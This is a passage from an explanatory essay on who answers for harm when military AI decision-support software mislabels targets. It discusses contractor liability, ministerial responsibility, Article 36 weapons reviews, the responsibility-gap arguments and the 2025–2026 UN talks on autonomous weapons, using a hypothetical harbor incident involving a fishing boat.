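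The supplier may have breached its contract, but the victims' families would find it hard to sue in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash. His father blamed the design of the escape hatch. The court held that a military supplier can avoid liability under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

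- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

This government-contractor defense is hard to apply to a model that learns from data. The government may have approved a required level of accuracy but nothing that determined how the model would treat fishing boats, and a court could then find the specifications too imprecise. If the contract required images to load within five seconds and they took longer, the supplier would fail the second condition. If it had known about the delay and told nobody, it would fail the third.

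Families who sue over a wartime attack might also have their suits dismissed. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of suits over Iran Air Flight 655, which USS Vincennes had shot down. The victims' families had sued the US government and companies that worked on the Aegis combat system. The court relied largely on an exception that bars claims arising from wartime combat activities, and it applied this to the companies as well. Later cases have tested how far this protection extends, so investigators should establish whether a supplier followed the military's instructions.

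The Small Wars Journal article argues that suppliers can influence a decision without making it, because their software helps determine which threats and options people see. In the harbor example, the screen displayed a red label before the image, which encouraged the operator to confirm too early. The contract should therefore cover how the software presents information as well as how accurately it classifies boats.

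A minister can be answerable for the fishing boat without having known about it. British ministers must correct mistakes in what they tell Parliament, and the government's code expects them to offer to resign if they knowingly mislead Parliament. The US defense secretary is not a member of Congress, but Congress can question the secretary, withhold money or, in an extreme case, impeach the secretary.

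The German colonel who ordered the 2009 Kunduz airstrike relied on an informant's report that no civilians were present. Federal prosecutors closed the criminal case against him in 2010 because they accepted that he had believed the report. But Franz Josef Jung, defense minister at the time of the strike, had already resigned from the cabinet over his ministry's handling of reports of civilian deaths.

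### Legal review of new weapons

Investigators should also ask whether a lawyer reviewed the software before anyone used it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Germany and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

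The treaty does not define those terms, so it is unclear whether they include decision-support systems. On a narrow reading, the harbor software is not a weapon because it labels boats but cannot fire at them. On a broader reading, it is part of a method of warfare because the navy uses it to choose which boats to attack.

The broader reading makes more sense for software that recommends targets, since its errors can determine whom a force attacks. That reading would not cover the pump forecasts, which do not affect how a force attacks. A tool that began in logistics and later helped choose weapons for strikes would need a new decision about whether to review it.

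Updates make the question harder. According to The Cove's article, Australia's March 2026 policy commits its armed forces to Article 36 reviews, but legal scholars still debate whether an updated decision-support system needs another one. The article calls for the Australian Defence Department to publish rules on when to repeat the review.

Reviewing every minor change would be impractical if a supplier updates its model each week. A reasonable rule would require a new review when an update changes the kinds of target the model can label, changes where a force uses it, or shifts its measured error rates by more than a set amount. In the harbor example, the rise from 0.71 to 0.86 for one boat would not prove that a new review was necessary, but a test on several hundred fishing boats could show whether the false-alarm rate had risen.

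Article 36 does not require governments to publish their reviews, but an overseer can at least ask for the date of a review and which model version and uses it covered. A lawful system can still be used unlawfully, so a favorable review does not justify a particular attack.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behavior well enough. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, creating what Matthias called a "responsibility gap". He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody could fairly answer for some of the harm they cause.

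Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He started from the premise that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and considered three candidates. The programmers could not foresee everything an autonomous weapon would do, and they would be even less responsible if they had warned its users of this. The commander's orders would not determine which target it chose. The machine could not suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

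Critics reply that people remain answerable for choosing to field and rely on a system. A commander who activates an unpredictable weapon near civilians takes a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have predicted which civilian it would hit. The law often holds people responsible for such risks, for example when a driver speeds through a crowded street.

Sparrow's argument has little force in the harbor example because people made every important decision. The commander lowered the threshold and ordered the interception, the supplier retrained the model, and somebody let the supplier install the update. Matthias's argument has little force either, because version 3.2 did not keep learning on its own. If investigators lacked the model version and screen record, they might be unable to say who was at fault, but people would still be responsible, and better logging could fix the lack of evidence.

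The argument is stronger if the software can fire without approval. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human must decide how to respond, they can catch the error by looking at the video. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, it may attack before anyone can intervene. Investigators could still ask who chose to use the weapon in waters full of fishing boats.

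Harm can also occur when nobody behaved badly. Suppose the model had passed a large test, the threshold was sensible, and the operator waited for an image that fog had made useless. The threat from drone boats was real, and the commander could not wait longer. It might be unfair to punish anyone. The state would still have to explain what happened, and it could compensate the families and change its procedures without finding a culprit. Sparrow would find this inadequate, because his argument requires a person responsible for the deaths. But human soldiers also make reasonable mistakes that kill civilians, and few people think all of them should be punished.

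One common answer to the responsibility gap is "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains that this requires people to understand a system well enough to intervene, and its behavior to be traceable to someone responsible. The paper acknowledges that the idea has no agreed definition and is not part of existing international humanitarian law. By this test, the harbor operator had too little control to carry most of the blame, because she could not see the image that would have given her reason to reject the alert, even though she was able to reject it.

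Wood offers another answer by comparing people who use opaque AI to animal handlers. A handler who unmuzzles a combat dog is responsible for its mistakes, and Wood argues that the handler of an AI system should likewise be responsible for what the system does. The handler would also have the authority to refuse to use the system when an attack seemed too dangerous for civilians.

In return, Wood would involve handlers throughout a system's life. They would watch it train, try to trick it, help engineers find out after a mission what went wrong, and have some say in how engineers retrain it. He prefers this comparison to the one some earlier authors made with child soldiers, which suggests that AI is as unpredictable as a frightened child. He also rejects a comparison with centaurs because it obscures how a system can act apart from its user.

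The proposal usefully names a responsible person before anything goes wrong. But the harbor operator had used version 3.2 for two days and had no part in its training. If the navy called her a handler without giving her the role Wood describes, it would make her responsible for choices the supplier and her superiors had made. By Wood's standards, they failed her by giving her an unfamiliar system.

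Wood also accepts that a networked AI can spread one error across many weapons, which a dog cannot do. If version 3.2 mislabels fishing boats at 40 harbors, holding 40 handlers responsible would do little to correct the shared fault. The handler approach can clarify who is responsible for using a system at each site, but someone else has to be responsible for the model the handlers share.

### Accountability in the UN talks

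Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts to draft possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

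Under the accountability section of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must use autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command and have effective internal ways to investigate possible violations. They should also provide understandable screens and train people in what the weapons can and cannot do.

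Other parts of the draft would also help investigators. Under the draft, states should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention, including through learning in use. This last measure addresses much of Matthias's concern.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the accountability section in March but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. The section also leaves civilian overseers with little to use, because it requires internal investigations but not independent ones, and does not list the records a force must keep.

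In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, supports a paragraph that would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It wanted the group to keep stronger language from a later draft, and it also asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

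The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. At a meeting the following week, its chair said that the report included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, so the earlier drafts are an unreliable guide to what governments accepted.

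Governments also disagree about the force of the agreed text. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide how people control these weapons. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards.

In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

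On November 21, the members agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The expert group may recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The month before, 163 states had supported a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument, and the ICRC urged governments to act on that call.

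Even a binding agreement might not cover the harbor software. The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The harbor software only labels boats, and people ordered the interception and fired. Unless governments widen that description, investigators in a case like this will have to rely on the existing law of war, their own country's rules and whatever records the unit kept.
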